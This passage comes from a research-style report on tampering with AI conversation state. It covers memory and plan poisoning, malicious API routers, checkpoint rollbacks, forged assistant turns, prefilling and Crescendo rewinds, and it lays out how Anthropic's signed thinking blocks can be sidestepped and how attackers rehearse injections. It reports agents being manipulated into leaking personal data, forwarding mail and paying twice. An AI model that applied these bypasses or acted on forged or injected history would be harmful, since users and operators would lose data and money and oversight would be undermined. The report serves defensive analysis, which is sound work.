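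Their benchmark, CrAIBench, also doesn't test whether an attacker can write the false memory, because it puts that memory directly into the model's context. It compares attacks that place the same core instructions in a tool result or in a retrieved memory. Memory attacks succeeded more often on every model. Tool-result attacks almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but memory attacks succeeded 55.1% of the time on the most advanced reasoning model they tested.

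The two versions also used different wording. Patlan and colleagues wrapped the tool-result version in an urgent message that named the user and the model, because that wrapper had worked best in earlier tests, but they introduced the memory version with a neutral phrase. Stronger models may have recognised the urgent wrapper as an attack, so greater trust in memory may not explain the whole gap.

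Telling the model to beware of harmful content or to ask the user before making a transaction greatly weakened the tool-result attacks but helped much less against false memories. One of the false memories was that the user had already approved the action and no confirmation was necessary. A confirmation rule is more reliable when the software enforces it than when the model decides whether it has been met.

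Fine-tuning helped much more. Patlan and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B on 3,000 harmless tasks and about 2,200 blockchain-related tasks with false memories added. The success rate of 121 memory attacks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model completed more of the users' tasks while under attack. The tasks were single-step, and the training data contained the same general kind of attack, so an attacker who knew about the training might do better.

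Patlan and colleagues also call for integrity checks on stored context. One way to do this is to label each memory with its source. If the software sets the label, a message from Discord can imitate the agent's history but can't change the source recorded for it. The software also has to keep track of sources when memories are summarised. If a model combines the owner's words and a stranger's into one note, the software should treat the whole note as untrusted. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists a similar proposal called MemLineage, which uses a memory's lineage to decide what to enforce.

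### Changing an agent's plan

Some agents keep nothing between sessions but still rely on stored text during a task. Agent-E, a web-browsing agent, writes a plan and checks it after every step. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) added malicious steps to that plan and false entries to the memory of a simpler agent, Browser-use. They assumed an attacker who could edit this stored text directly but couldn't change the user's request, the web pages or the system instructions.

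The attacker tried to send the user's name, date of birth and address to another website during 45 ordinary browsing tasks. Without defences, both altered context and malicious web pages succeeded more than 80% of the time. Marking web content as data and adding safety instructions made the web-page attacks succeed much less often, but altered context still succeeded 46% of the time on Agent-E and 63% on Browser-use.

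The most successful changes linked the user's task to the theft. In a recipe search, for example, the added steps might tell the agent to search for nearby restaurants, look up the user's address to find the closest one, and send the address to the attacker. On Browser-use, steps unrelated to the task succeeded 19% of the time, related ones 31% and linked ones 63%. In a separate test on Agent-E, related steps changed the agent's answers to 94.7% of opinion questions but only 18.7% of factual ones.

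Patlan and colleagues call this the weakest form of context manipulation because the attacker can edit only one part of the context. That part is unusually valuable, though, since the planner treats it as its own work. Someone who controls only a web page would first need a way to alter it, and the chance of harm is then

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{write})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{write}).$$

The study measures how often an attack succeeds once the plan has been altered (46%), but not how often an outsider could alter it. If an outsider could do so in one attempt out of 20, the overall success rate would be about 2.3%. As evidence that such access is possible, Patlan and colleagues mention insecure storage on users' devices, compromised browser extensions and a publicly accessible DeepSeek database that exposed chats and access keys. The DeepSeek case shows that outsiders can reach stored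 conversations, but not that anyone changed them.

### Services between the agent and the model

An API router passes requests from an agent to one or more model providers. Developers use routers to switch between models, manage keys and reduce costs. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a router handles the full text of every prompt, response and tool result in readable form. A malicious router can therefore control the content, position, role label and timing of any text it inserts, without having to trick the model into reading it.

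The router can also change a response after the model has written it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that a coding agent's responses may contain file edits and shell commands, so the changes can affect the software project. If the client stores the conversation history, the agent sends the altered response back with its next request, and the model receives a forged turn that neither the developer nor the user knows about.

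Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid and 400 free routers. Nine of the 428 injected malicious code, and two tried to evade detection by acting only under certain conditions. Seventeen touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency using a key that belonged to the researchers. The team bought the paid routers from online marketplaces and storefronts and found the free ones in public communities, so these rates may not apply to established commercial services.

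An honest router can also expose its users if it relies on a compromised service further along. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoy services and obtained 99 credentials across 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In 401 sessions, the agent was already set to act without asking for approval, so a malicious command could have run immediately.

Liu and colleagues tested three defenses that run on the client: a policy gate that blocks actions by default, a screen for unusual responses, and an append-only log. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) argues that screening and logging can't prove where a response came from, so an altered tool call in a valid format can still get through. It proposes that providers sign their responses, which would reveal changes to them. But unless the signature also covered the request, the router could alter the prompt and pass on a validly signed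 answer. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* instead proposes running routers inside protected hardware that can prove what software it is running.

### Restored checkpoints

A checkpoint can cause harm even if nobody has tampered with it. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that removes malware from a project, scans the files and records that they are clean. If someone then restores the old files but keeps the newer conversation, the malware returns while the agent still has a genuine record of a clean scan, so it may release the infected project as verified. The outsider who planted the malware never touches the checkpoint, but does need a rollback to happen at the right time.

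The problem is that a checkpoint usually covers only part of what the agent depends on. In slightly simplified form, Wu and colleagues describe the state after a rollback as

$$\widehat X=\big((s_i)_{i\in K},\,(\rho_j)_{j\notin K},\,W_{\text{now}}\big).$$

$K$ is the set of components the checkpoint covers, such as the files, and $s_i$ is the saved state of each one. The other components have states $\rho_j$, which may come from a different time, and $W_{\text{now}}$ is the current state of the outside world. Each part may be correct on its own, even though they never existed together.

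Existing tools can restore an agent's files and conversation to different points in time. Cline, a coding agent, lets users restore the files, the task history or both. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, restores files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation. Wu and colleagues used rollbacks to bypass a malware check in Hermes, forward mail without permission in Cline and make a double payment in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. They also tested five systems on 347 benchmark tasks each and found that recovery failures were common. Those tests measured how often the conditions for an attack arise, but not how often an outsider could exploit them.

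Language models make duplicate actions harder to catch. A conventional program that retries a payment can send an identical request, which lets the payment service recognise the duplicate. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that an agent restored from a checkpoint may write a slightly different request, which the service treats as new. A rollback can also let an agent reuse a single-use credential. Their defence, also called ACRFence, records irreversible actions outside the checkpoint. After a rollback, the agent must either reuse the recorded result or continue as a separate branch, so it can't silently repeat the payment.

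## What have model providers done to prevent edits?

Model providers protect hidden reasoning from editing much more than the visible conversation. Anthropic now checks whether anything before a saved piece of Claude's reasoning has changed, and it no longer lets callers write the start of a reply for its newer models. But a developer with an API key can still send Claude a conversation containing an earlier answer that Claude never gave.

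### Storing the history or signing it

For models behind an API, Russinovich and Salem propose two defences against the Context Compliance Attack. The provider can store the history, or it can sign the history that the caller keeps so that it can detect changes. They warn that storing every chat for every user could cost a lot and consider signatures easier to scale. In Microsoft's blog post, Russinovich also suggests keeping only limited state on the server.

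Some customers don't want the provider to store their data. OpenAI lets organisations enrol in zero data retention, and its *Reasoning models* explains that they must then carry the model's reasoning from turn to turn themselves. Even when OpenAI stores the history, it may not be genuine, because developers can add hard-coded assistant messages to it. One developer described doing this in a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *`responses` corrupts previous conversations `assistant` item*.

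Russinovich and Salem don't specify a signature scheme, but a simple one could work as follows in the France conversation. The provider has a secret key $k$ and uses a message authentication code (MAC), a function that turns the key and a text into a short tag. Changing the text changes the tag, and nobody can feasibly compute the right tag without the key. After the model answers the first question, the provider computes

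$$t_1=\mathrm{MAC}_k(s,q_1,a_1),$$

where $s$ is the developer's instructions, $q_1$ is the question and $a_1$ is "Paris". It returns $t_1$ with the answer, and the caller sends both back with the second question. The provider then recomputes the tag from the transcript it receives. If the caller has changed "Paris" to "Lyon", the tags don't match and the provider rejects the request. If they match, the model answers and the provider issues a tag for the longer transcript:

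$$t_2=\mathrm{MAC}_k(s,q_1,a_1,q_2,a_2).$$

Each tag has to cover the whole transcript. If the provider signed each answer separately, a caller could ask for help with a birthday party, receive a signed "Yes, I'd be glad to help", and move that answer into a conversation about malware. The tag would still be valid, even though the model had agreed to something else.

This scheme puts little burden on the provider. A typical tag is 32 bytes regardless of the length of the conversation, and computing it takes very little work compared with running the model. The provider has to store a key but no transcripts. The burden on developers is greater. They could no longer shorten a chat, supply a sample dialogue or continue a conversation that began on another company's model, because those transcripts would not have a valid tag.

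Signatures also don't stop a rewind. The caller can delete the second exchange and send back $t_1$, which is still the correct tag for what remains. To prevent this, the provider would have to store the latest tag of every conversation, which would also block legitimate branches. Signatures don't make the signed text trustworthy either. If the model reads a poisoned web page, or a user pastes an imitated conversation into a message, the provider signs that text along with everything else.

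Russinovich and Salem say that a model people run on their own hardware would itself have to reject histories with invalid signatures. This seems unlikely to stop a determined attacker, who can edit the model's weights. The software that signs each new answer would also need a secret key, which would be on the attacker's own computer.

### Anthropic's preserved thinking

Since September 2026, Anthropic has used a limited form of signed history. The API returns Claude's reasoning as encrypted thinking blocks, which the caller sends back on later turns. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a user could edit the conversation before a thinking block to get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning. Anthropic introduced signed history mainly to stop people from training other models on this reasoning without permission, which it calls illicit distillation.

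Other people had also found weaknesses in encrypted reasoning. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a post on a cryptography blog, describes a weekend project and plays down the vulnerability it exposed. An August 2026 update reports that European researchers had since turned the idea into a working attack.

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the new check uses a signature on each thinking block that ties the block to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools and every earlier message. When the caller sends the block back, the API checks that all of these are unchanged and that the current model can read the block. If so, Claude receives its earlier reasoning.

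If something has changed, the API rejects the request by default and returns an error that identifies the first block to fail. Developers can instead have the API remove that block and every later thinking block. The request then succeeds, but Claude answers without the removed reasoning. The API can also report which blocks it removed.

Each thinking block also records the one before it. A caller can remove blocks from the start of the history, but removing one from the middle invalidates all the later ones.

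Whether the check applies depends on the model and on the age of the account.

| Model | Accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Applies | Applies |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Applies | Doesn't apply |

The same rules cover Claude accounts on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. It had written in its Fable 5.1 documentation that later models would enforce the check for everyone, but Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 still exempt older accounts. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, those accounts get an error only if they opt in.

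It is also unclear whether enforcement applies when a request goes through an API router. One such service, OpenRouter, has published two versions of its guide to Fable 5.1. In one, OpenRouter says that enforcement depends on the route a request takes, while in the other it says that requests through its service aren't subject to enforcement.

Anthropic also restricts which accounts and models can use a thinking block. On Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that created a block, or an account linked to it, can have the model read it. This helps protect private information in leaked transcripts and makes it harder for someone to keep using harvested transcripts after Anthropic bans their account. Each model can also read reasoning from only some other models. For example, Opus 5.5 can read blocks from Opus 5, but not from Fable or Mythos models. In both cases,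 the API drops the unreadable blocks and lets the request continue.

### What the check doesn't catch

Suppose Claude has answered the first two questions in the France conversation, with a thinking block before each answer. The caller is about to send the question about Madrid. The table applies Anthropic's rules to several changes the caller might make before sending it.

| Change to the history | First thinking block | Second thinking block |
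|---|---|---|
| None | Valid | Valid |
| Change the developer's instructions | Invalid | Invalid |
| Change "Paris" to "Lyon" | Valid | Invalid |
| Change the population figure | Valid | Valid |
| Delete the population question and its answer | Valid | No longer sent |
| Remove both thinking blocks and change "Paris" to "Lyon" | No longer sent | No longer sent |

Anthropic's documentation doesn't list the changed population figure or the deleted exchange, so those results are inferences from its rules.

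Rewinding should therefore still work, because deleting turns from the end of a conversation doesn't change anything before the remaining thinking blocks, and their signatures stay valid. An attacker using Crescendo could delete a refused question and try a different one, and Claude would keep its reasoning from the earlier turns.

The most recent answer should also be editable, because its thinking block comes before it. If the caller changes the population figure and then asks about Madrid, the signature on Claude's next thinking block will cover the false figure, and the API will from then on require the caller to keep that figure unchanged. A malicious router that alters answers on their way to the agent could exploit the same gap.

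The simplest way to avoid the check is to leave out the thinking blocks. Anthropic recommends that developers whose requests fail remove all the saved reasoning, keep the visible text and tool requests, and try again. An attacker can do the same with an altered transcript, or invent a conversation that never had any thinking blocks. The Context Compliance Attack needs only a forged answer in visible text, so preserved thinking doesn't block it. Claude may still refuse the request, but that depends on its training and other safeguards.

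So the check can show that the history hasn't changed since Claude produced a particular piece of reasoning, but not that Claude wrote the answers in that history. Microsoft's proposal would go further if the provider also rejected every assistant message without a valid signature.

An append-only rule doesn't stop anyone from asking for the model's reasoning in a new message. As a separate safeguard, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 may decline requests that push it to reproduce its reasoning in its answer.

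### What developers have to change

Anthropic acknowledges that developers have legitimate reasons to edit earlier turns. It expects client-side compaction to be the most common problem. Many developers' programs replace the oldest turns with a summary and keep the recent ones word for word. But Claude produced the thinking blocks in those recent turns when the full history was still there, so they no longer match the shortened history.

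Anthropic recommends replacing the entire conversation with a summary and a new instruction. This leaves no old thinking blocks to check, and Anthropic reports that it performs about as well as more elaborate methods for most workloads. A developer who wants to keep recent turns can remove the thinking blocks from those turns or use server-side compaction, a beta feature in which the API returns a signed summary that the developer puts in place of the old messages. The thinking blocks in the remaining turns then stay valid under certain conditions.

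Several other habits also break the check:

- Some programs update the system prompt on every request, for instance with the current time. Developers now have to add a new system message at the point where something changes.
- Coding agents often add a reminder after a tool result and delete it from the next request. Anthropic offers temporary messages that stay in the transcript but that the model stops receiving after the next user message.
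- An agent may gain or lose tools during a session. The developer has to announce the change in a new message instead of editing the original list.
- A link to the latest screenshot may return a different image each time. The check covers the image itself, so the developer has to upload a fixed copy.

Deleting a turn from the middle of a conversation is harder to replace. If the developer's program deletes one, all the later thinking blocks become invalid. Anthropic's servers can clear old tool results without invalidating them, because the check uses what the caller sent rather than the shortened version the model receives.

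Letting the API drop the invalid blocks avoids errors, but Anthropic warns that Claude may then produce significantly more output tokens, which the developer pays for. Anthropic advises using this option only as a stopgap. People who use Claude.ai or Anthropic's own coding tool don't have to do anything, because those products manage the thinking blocks for them.

Even without the security check, developers have a financial reason to leave earlier text unchanged. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, or $0.20 per million for tokens that the API reads from its cache. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore costs 40 cents to process without the cache and 2 cents with it. After an edit near the beginning, the API has to process nearly all of the text again at the full price.

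### The end of prefilling on newer Claude models

Anthropic used to recommend prefilling, in which a developer writes the start of Claude's reply. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* shows developers how to start a reply with an opening brace so that Claude skips the introduction and produces JSON, a data format that programs can read. Developers could also start a reply with a character's name in brackets to keep Claude in role.

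Prefilling no longer works on newer Claude models. The *Model Migration Guide* for Claude warns that prefills cause errors on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and directs developers to other features, most often a setting that constrains the output format. In *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, a complaint on Google's developer forum from June 2026, a user quotes the error message "The conversation must end with a user message."

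The restriction applies only to the last message. When the client holds the history, the caller still has to send the earlier assistant messages because the model doesn't store them. To reject invented answers while accepting real ones, the API would need a way to verify who wrote the visible text, such as Microsoft's signatures.

An ordinary compatibility fix can convert a prefill into a forged turn. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes an update to Agno, a framework for building agents. Conversations that ended with an assistant message had been failing on newer Claude models, so Agno now automatically adds a user message to the end. The API accepts the request, and the text that would have been a prefill becomes an earlier assistant turn.

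With prefills removed, an attacker can no longer write the first words of Claude's reply. In Li and colleagues' tests on Claude Sonnet 4, forging an earlier turn revealed fewer secret details than prefilling the reply. This suggests that removing prefills weakens this kind of attack without stopping it, though the difference may not be the same for harmful requests or newer models.

Struppek and colleagues skipped GPT-OSS's reasoning and prefilled its final answer. Anthropic also blocks this method on Opus 5.5, where callers can't prefill the answer or turn off thinking.

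### Encrypted reasoning at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also returns a model's reasoning in encrypted form. Developers who manage their own conversation history once had to request these reasoning items, but the Responses API now includes them by default. In OpenAI's earlier account of a multi-turn conversation, the model's reasoning didn't carry over from one step to the next, but according to its guide to GPT-5.6, the model can reuse reasoning items across turns.

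OpenAI tells developers to preserve the history that produced a reasoning item and notes that edits can affect reasoning. This resembles Anthropic's rule, but OpenAI's guide to conversation state presents it as advice and doesn't mention any error or dropped item if developers ignore it. The guide also still shows developers how to write earlier assistant messages by hand. Encryption hides the reasoning from the caller but does not by itself prevent changes to the text around it.

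OpenAI checks which organisation a reasoning item came from. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes a failure in LiteLLM, software that connects applications to many models. LiteLLM was spreading requests across several API keys. When a follow-up request used a key from a different organisation than the one that had produced the reasoning, OpenAI's API couldn't verify the encrypted content and the request failed. Anthropic's newer models have a similar restriction on accounts, but they drop the reasoning and continue.

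Google's equivalent is the thought signature, which Google's *Thought signatures* defines as an encrypted representation of the model's internal thought process. The caller should return it exactly as received. Despite the name, it contains the reasoning itself as well as allowing a check. Gemini 3 models require these signatures for function calling (tool use). According to Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*, this stricter rule is meant to improve the model's performance at function calling.

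Google's API applies the rule only to function calls that come after the user's latest ordinary message. At each step, the first function call must include its signature, or the API returns an error. Suppose a user asks Gemini to book a flight, and the model calls one function to search for flights and then another to reserve a seat. The developer has to return both signatures while the model works on that request. Once the user sends a new message, the API no longer validates those calls.

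This helps catch a program that loses the model's reasoning halfway through a task. It offers much less protection against a caller who rewrites an old answer, because strict validation doesn't cover earlier turns and the documented error is for a missing signature, not altered visible text.

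## Which adversaries can reset, rewrite or inject in practice?

Almost anyone who uses a chat product can reset a conversation, and many can rewind one. Far fewer can change the model's earlier answers or write the start of its next one. The table compares seven kinds of adversary. Entries marked † are inferences from how the systems work, and the others are based on product documentation or a demonstrated case. The last column rates how likely the provider or victim is to notice. These ratings are rough because nobody seems to have measured this.

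| Adversary | Reset | Rewind | Forge turns | Prefill | Inject | Chance of being noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of a consumer chat product | Yes | Often, by editing or branching | Usually only an imitation in their own message | No† | Into their own chats† | Moderate† |
| Direct API customer | Yes | Yes | Yes, in visible text | On some models | Into their own requests | Low for a few requests†, higher for large campaigns |
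| User of an app that trusts client-held history | Yes | Yes† | Yes | If the app and the model allow it† | Into their own chats† | Low† |
| Author of content an agent reads | No† | No† | Only an imitation | No† | Yes | Low until the attack does damage† |
| Compromised client or intermediary | Yes† | If it handles the full history† | Yes† | If the model allows it† | Yes | Low if it attacks selectively |
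| Insider | Depends on access† | Depends on access† | Depends on access† | Depends on access† | Depends on access† | Depends on the company's own logs† |
| Operator of open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost none† |

Chat users and API customers mostly edit their own conversations, usually to get something the model would otherwise refuse. Web authors, intermediaries and insiders interfere with someone else's conversation, and the victim may lose money or data.

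API customers can forge visible turns. OpenAI and Anthropic both document how to write earlier assistant messages by hand. Customers also supply the results of any tools they run, so they can make those up too. Newer Claude models reject prefilling, while several companies that host open models allow it.

Some apps accidentally give their users nearly the same powers. The website plugins in *When AI Meets the Web* accepted whatever history the browser sent, including forged assistant messages. The model's provider probably receives all of an app's traffic under one API key, so it may not be able to tell which user forged a message. If the app keeps no copy of the chat, it can't check the history it receives against the original.

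An outsider who steals a customer's API key can do what the customer can do through the API. *Thread*, an entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an adversary who uses a victim's key to add instructions to any of the victim's threads. It also points out that in a shared Slack channel, one participant's message can affect how an agent later treats everyone else.

An employee of the company that built an app could, with the right access, change a customer's conversation between two messages without stealing anything. OpenAI lets developers view stored responses in a dashboard. It keeps the items in conversation objects beyond the usual 30 days, and developers can add and delete those items. Patlan and colleagues mention insiders as a possible route into an agent's memory, but they didn't demonstrate such an attack.

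People who run open models themselves have every power listed in the table, and no provider receives their requests. They also need these attacks least, because they can download a version of the model that no longer refuses.

### What chat products let users edit

ChatGPT users can return to an earlier point in a conversation by editing any of their own messages, retrying any response, or branching from a response into a new chat, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* (June 2026). Retrying produces another answer to the same message, which helps an attacker only if the answers vary. Branching copies the conversation up to the chosen point. The original stays intact (Ars Technica, *ChatGPT’s new branching feature is a good reminder*, 2025), so an attacker can build a promising opening once and use it repeatedly.

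None of these controls lets users write the assistant's words or cut a refusal out of the middle of a chat while keeping what came after it. According to a reply in *Delete individual messages*, a July 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, users can delete a whole chat or a branch but not a single message.

In spring 2026, OpenAI limited editing and retrying in ChatGPT to the latest exchange, according to AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Quietly Restricts Message Editing to Most Recent Prompt Only*. A user complained in *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses* that sending a new message permanently locked the previous one. By June, OpenAI's help page again said users could edit any message. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a newer page from October, doesn't cover editing.

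The spring restriction would probably have done little to stop Crescendo, which usually needs to replace only the question the model has just refused. It would have been a bigger obstacle to someone who wanted to go back several turns and try a different line of questioning.

A tester can't assume that every chat window has the same editing limits as ChatGPT. CassidyAI's *Editing a chat message* says that users of that workplace assistant can edit their own messages and regenerate answers but can't edit what the AI wrote. LibreChat is an open-source chat interface that organisations can host themselves. Its *Message Actions* page says that the edit button also appears under the assistant's replies, so a user can forge a turn without writing any code.

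Editing a message also doesn't necessarily erase the original. The website Artificial Ideas reports that Claude and ChatGPT keep the original version behind a toggle, while Gemini overwrites it. The site is a weak source, and it reports that Gemini's behaviour had changed within the previous couple of weeks. If the provider keeps the original, it can still find the refused question after the user has removed it from the model's context.

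### Rehearsing on a copy

Someone who plants text on a web page can't reset a stranger's agent or rewind it after a failed attempt, but they can test the attack first on their own account with the same product. They ask its assistant to read a draft of the page and start a new chat whenever the draft fails, so the victim's agent reads only the final draft.

How much rehearsal helps an attacker depends on why attempts fail. If one of the attacker's ten drafts always works and the other nine never do, a draft picked at random has a 10% chance of success, but an attacker who rehearses on an exact copy can find the working draft and use it. If instead every draft works 10% of the time because the model's output is random, rehearsal can't identify a better draft, and the chance of success stays at 10%.

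Anthropic's injection results for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.1% success on one attempt and 20.0% within 15, do not show whether an injection that works once will work again. Suppose an attacker rehearses up to 15 times on a perfect copy. If whatever worked once always worked again, the attacker would succeed on delivery about 20% of the time. If success were pure chance, with the same odds for every draft and target, the rate would stay at 3.1%.

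Luck can also mislead the attacker. If an attacker tests 50 drafts three times each, and each draft works 30% of the time, on average one or two drafts will succeed in all three trials. The attacker may expect such a draft to be reliable, but it will still fail 70% of the time.

A copy can be a poor guide even after many trials:

- **The victim may have a different model.** In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, free users get GPT-5.6 Luna, while paying users can choose Sol or the newer GPT-6. In Anthropic's tests, repeated injection succeeded more than twice as often on Luna as on Sol. Rehearsing on a free account could therefore make an attack on a paying user look easier than it is.
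- **The product may have extra safeguards.** As VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.8 showed, safeguards can stop nearly all the attacks that would otherwise succeed. An attacker who rehearses through the API may never encounter the product's filters.
- **The victim's request matters.** Patlan and colleagues' malicious steps worked best when they were linked to the user's task, but an outsider has to guess what the victim will ask.
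- **The attacker can't copy the victim's personal data.** Saved memories, custom instructions and connected email accounts all add text to the conversation state, and they differ from user to user.

Rehearsing on an entirely different model is less reliable still, since replayed Crescendo questions worked well for some tasks and almost never for others.

The best case for the attacker is an agent that works the same way for everyone, such as a shop's public help assistant with no long-term memory, because the attacker can practise on the real system. But the operator may change the model or its filters before the real attack, and the practice attempts leave records on the operator's servers. Practising on a downloaded model avoids leaving those records, but the model is a less accurate copy of the real system.

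### What repeated attempts cost

Message limits slow down some attacks much more than others. According to OpenAI's June help page, ChatGPT Plus subscribers could send GPT-5.5 up to 160 messages every three hours before the chat switched to a smaller model. That would allow 32 complete five-message conversations. If each new branch counted as only one message against the limit, an attacker could send a four-message opening once and then try 156 different final questions. An attack that needed 10,000 attempts, at one message each, would take almost eight days on one account.

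According to OpenAI's October page, free users have unlimited everyday text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse. In practice, an attacker with a free account can continue until OpenAI notices the attack and restricts the account. According to the June page, ChatGPT's terms prohibit automated data extraction, account sharing and resale, so an automated attack could break the rules even if each message looked harmless.

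A simple model shows what bans can achieve. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability $d$. The chance of success before a ban is

$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-d)}.$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 1% chance of a ban, the attacker eventually succeeds 84% of the time. Raising the chance of a ban to 20% cuts this to 21%. But an attacker with ten separate accounts would still succeed about 90% of the time, unless the provider could link the accounts and ban them together.

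Large operations do work this way. In February 2026, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* reported that one network reselling access to Claude had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed suspicious requests with ordinary customers' traffic and replaced each account that Anthropic banned with a new one.

Anthropic has since tried to make replacement accounts harder and more expensive to use. It strengthened verification for education, research and startup accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes monitoring across accounts for similar wording, shared payment methods and regular timing. Some bans came less than two hours after an operation began. Since 24 September,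 Anthropic has also charged for some requests that it blocks.

These measures can also block legitimate customers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic claims a false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, the system could wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Some customers would then pay for a request that got no answer.

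Such monitoring is better suited to finding industrial campaigns than to finding a person who wants one forbidden answer. A complete Crescendo attempt may take only 15 messages, and a forged conversation only one request. Against these attackers, the model's refusals and the filters on individual requests matter more than looking for patterns across thousands of accounts.

### Evidence from real campaigns

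The clearest evidence that real adversaries edit conversations comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Anthropic says that changing the earlier turns of a conversation is "a common and publicly documented technique" in illicit campaigns to distil Claude. Claude's hidden reasoning is the main target because it is especially useful for training.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) describes Anthropic's later accusations, which covered at least seven Chinese laboratories and much larger numbers.

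| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | June and July |

Not all of these exchanges involved edited history. Alibaba's campaign added a fixed instruction to every request, which any API customer can do. Moonshot's campaign allegedly included a replay attack, which reused material from one session in another. Anthropic says its new check on earlier turns is meant to stop people from replaying reasoning under different, possibly hostile instructions. The published totals don't show how many exchanges used replay.

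The campaigns also differed in how conspicuous each account's traffic was. Moonshot sent about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, no more than an ordinary user might send. Alibaba used more than 3,500 accounts and reached nearly three million exchanges on its busiest day, an average of as many as 850 per account.

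Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi models, but the answers came from Claude. Infobae reports that DeepSeek similarly diverted requests from people using its models through outside coding tools. In both cases, an intermediary secretly controlled where conversations went. Neither case shows that the company altered answers to harm its customers, although a company in that position could.

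Most of the detail comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations in a joint advisory about distillation by Chinese companies. According to MeriTalk, the agencies named six companies and said they had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude.

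Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes several changes, including limits on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier, usage caps and bans. Because the estimate covers their combined effect, it doesn't show how much the check on edited history contributed. KultureGeek points out that nobody has independently audited the figures and that attackers may have moved to other providers.

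There is also evidence of injection outside research laboratories. Microsoft found 31 companies trying to plant favourable messages in assistants' memories, and Automation Switch's *How AI agent memory gets poisoned* lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot among the assistants involved. The nine API routers that Liu and colleagues caught injecting malicious code were also real services, though the researchers found them through their own tests.

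The evidence on forged answers, prefills and restored checkpoints comes mainly from researchers' experiments. These show what an adversary with the right access could do, but not how often criminals do it. Criminals who edit transcripts on their own computers would rarely leave public evidence, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the practice is rare.

### How official classifications treat these powers

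Widely used lists of attacks or risks include MITRE's ATLAS and those maintained by the software security non-profit OWASP and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). None of these lists divides adversaries quite as the table does.

MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers attempts to manipulate an agent's context to change its behaviour persistently. The entry has separate subcategories for memory and chat threads. Zenity, a security company, helped MITRE add it as one of 14 techniques and subtechniques for attacks on agents. The definition is broad enough to include a forged turn, but in all its examples the attacker adds instructions. Deleting a refusal doesn't fit as easily, because the attacker removes text and may want only one answer rather than a lasting change.

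A copy of MITRE's ATLAS data in insidejob's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* lists the technique under persistence (ways to keep influence over a system) and labels it as demonstrated in research or controlled environments. That label seems to understate the evidence for memory attacks, since Microsoft has found companies attempting them on real users. The label may still be accurate if MITRE requires confirmed success, because Microsoft counted attempts.

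OWASP's list of ten risks for agentic applications includes memory and context poisoning. *ASI06*, a third-party guide named after the entry's code, emphasises that an attacker may need to poison a memory only once to affect every later session. The guide contrasts this with a stateless model, where earlier requests can't contaminate later ones. That contrast leaves out history held by the client, where a caller can forge the model's earlier answers and send them to a stateless API.

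NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning covers access in more detail. For generative models, it distinguishes between attackers who can send queries, those who control resources the model reads, such as web pages, and those who control the training data or the model itself. The author of a poisoned web page and the operator of an open model therefore fall into different categories. But a person typing into ChatGPT and an API customer who makes up the assistant's turns both seem to have query access, even though only the API customer can carry out the Context Compliance Attack as Russinovich and Salem describe it.

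## Do models notice edited histories, and how does that affect tests?

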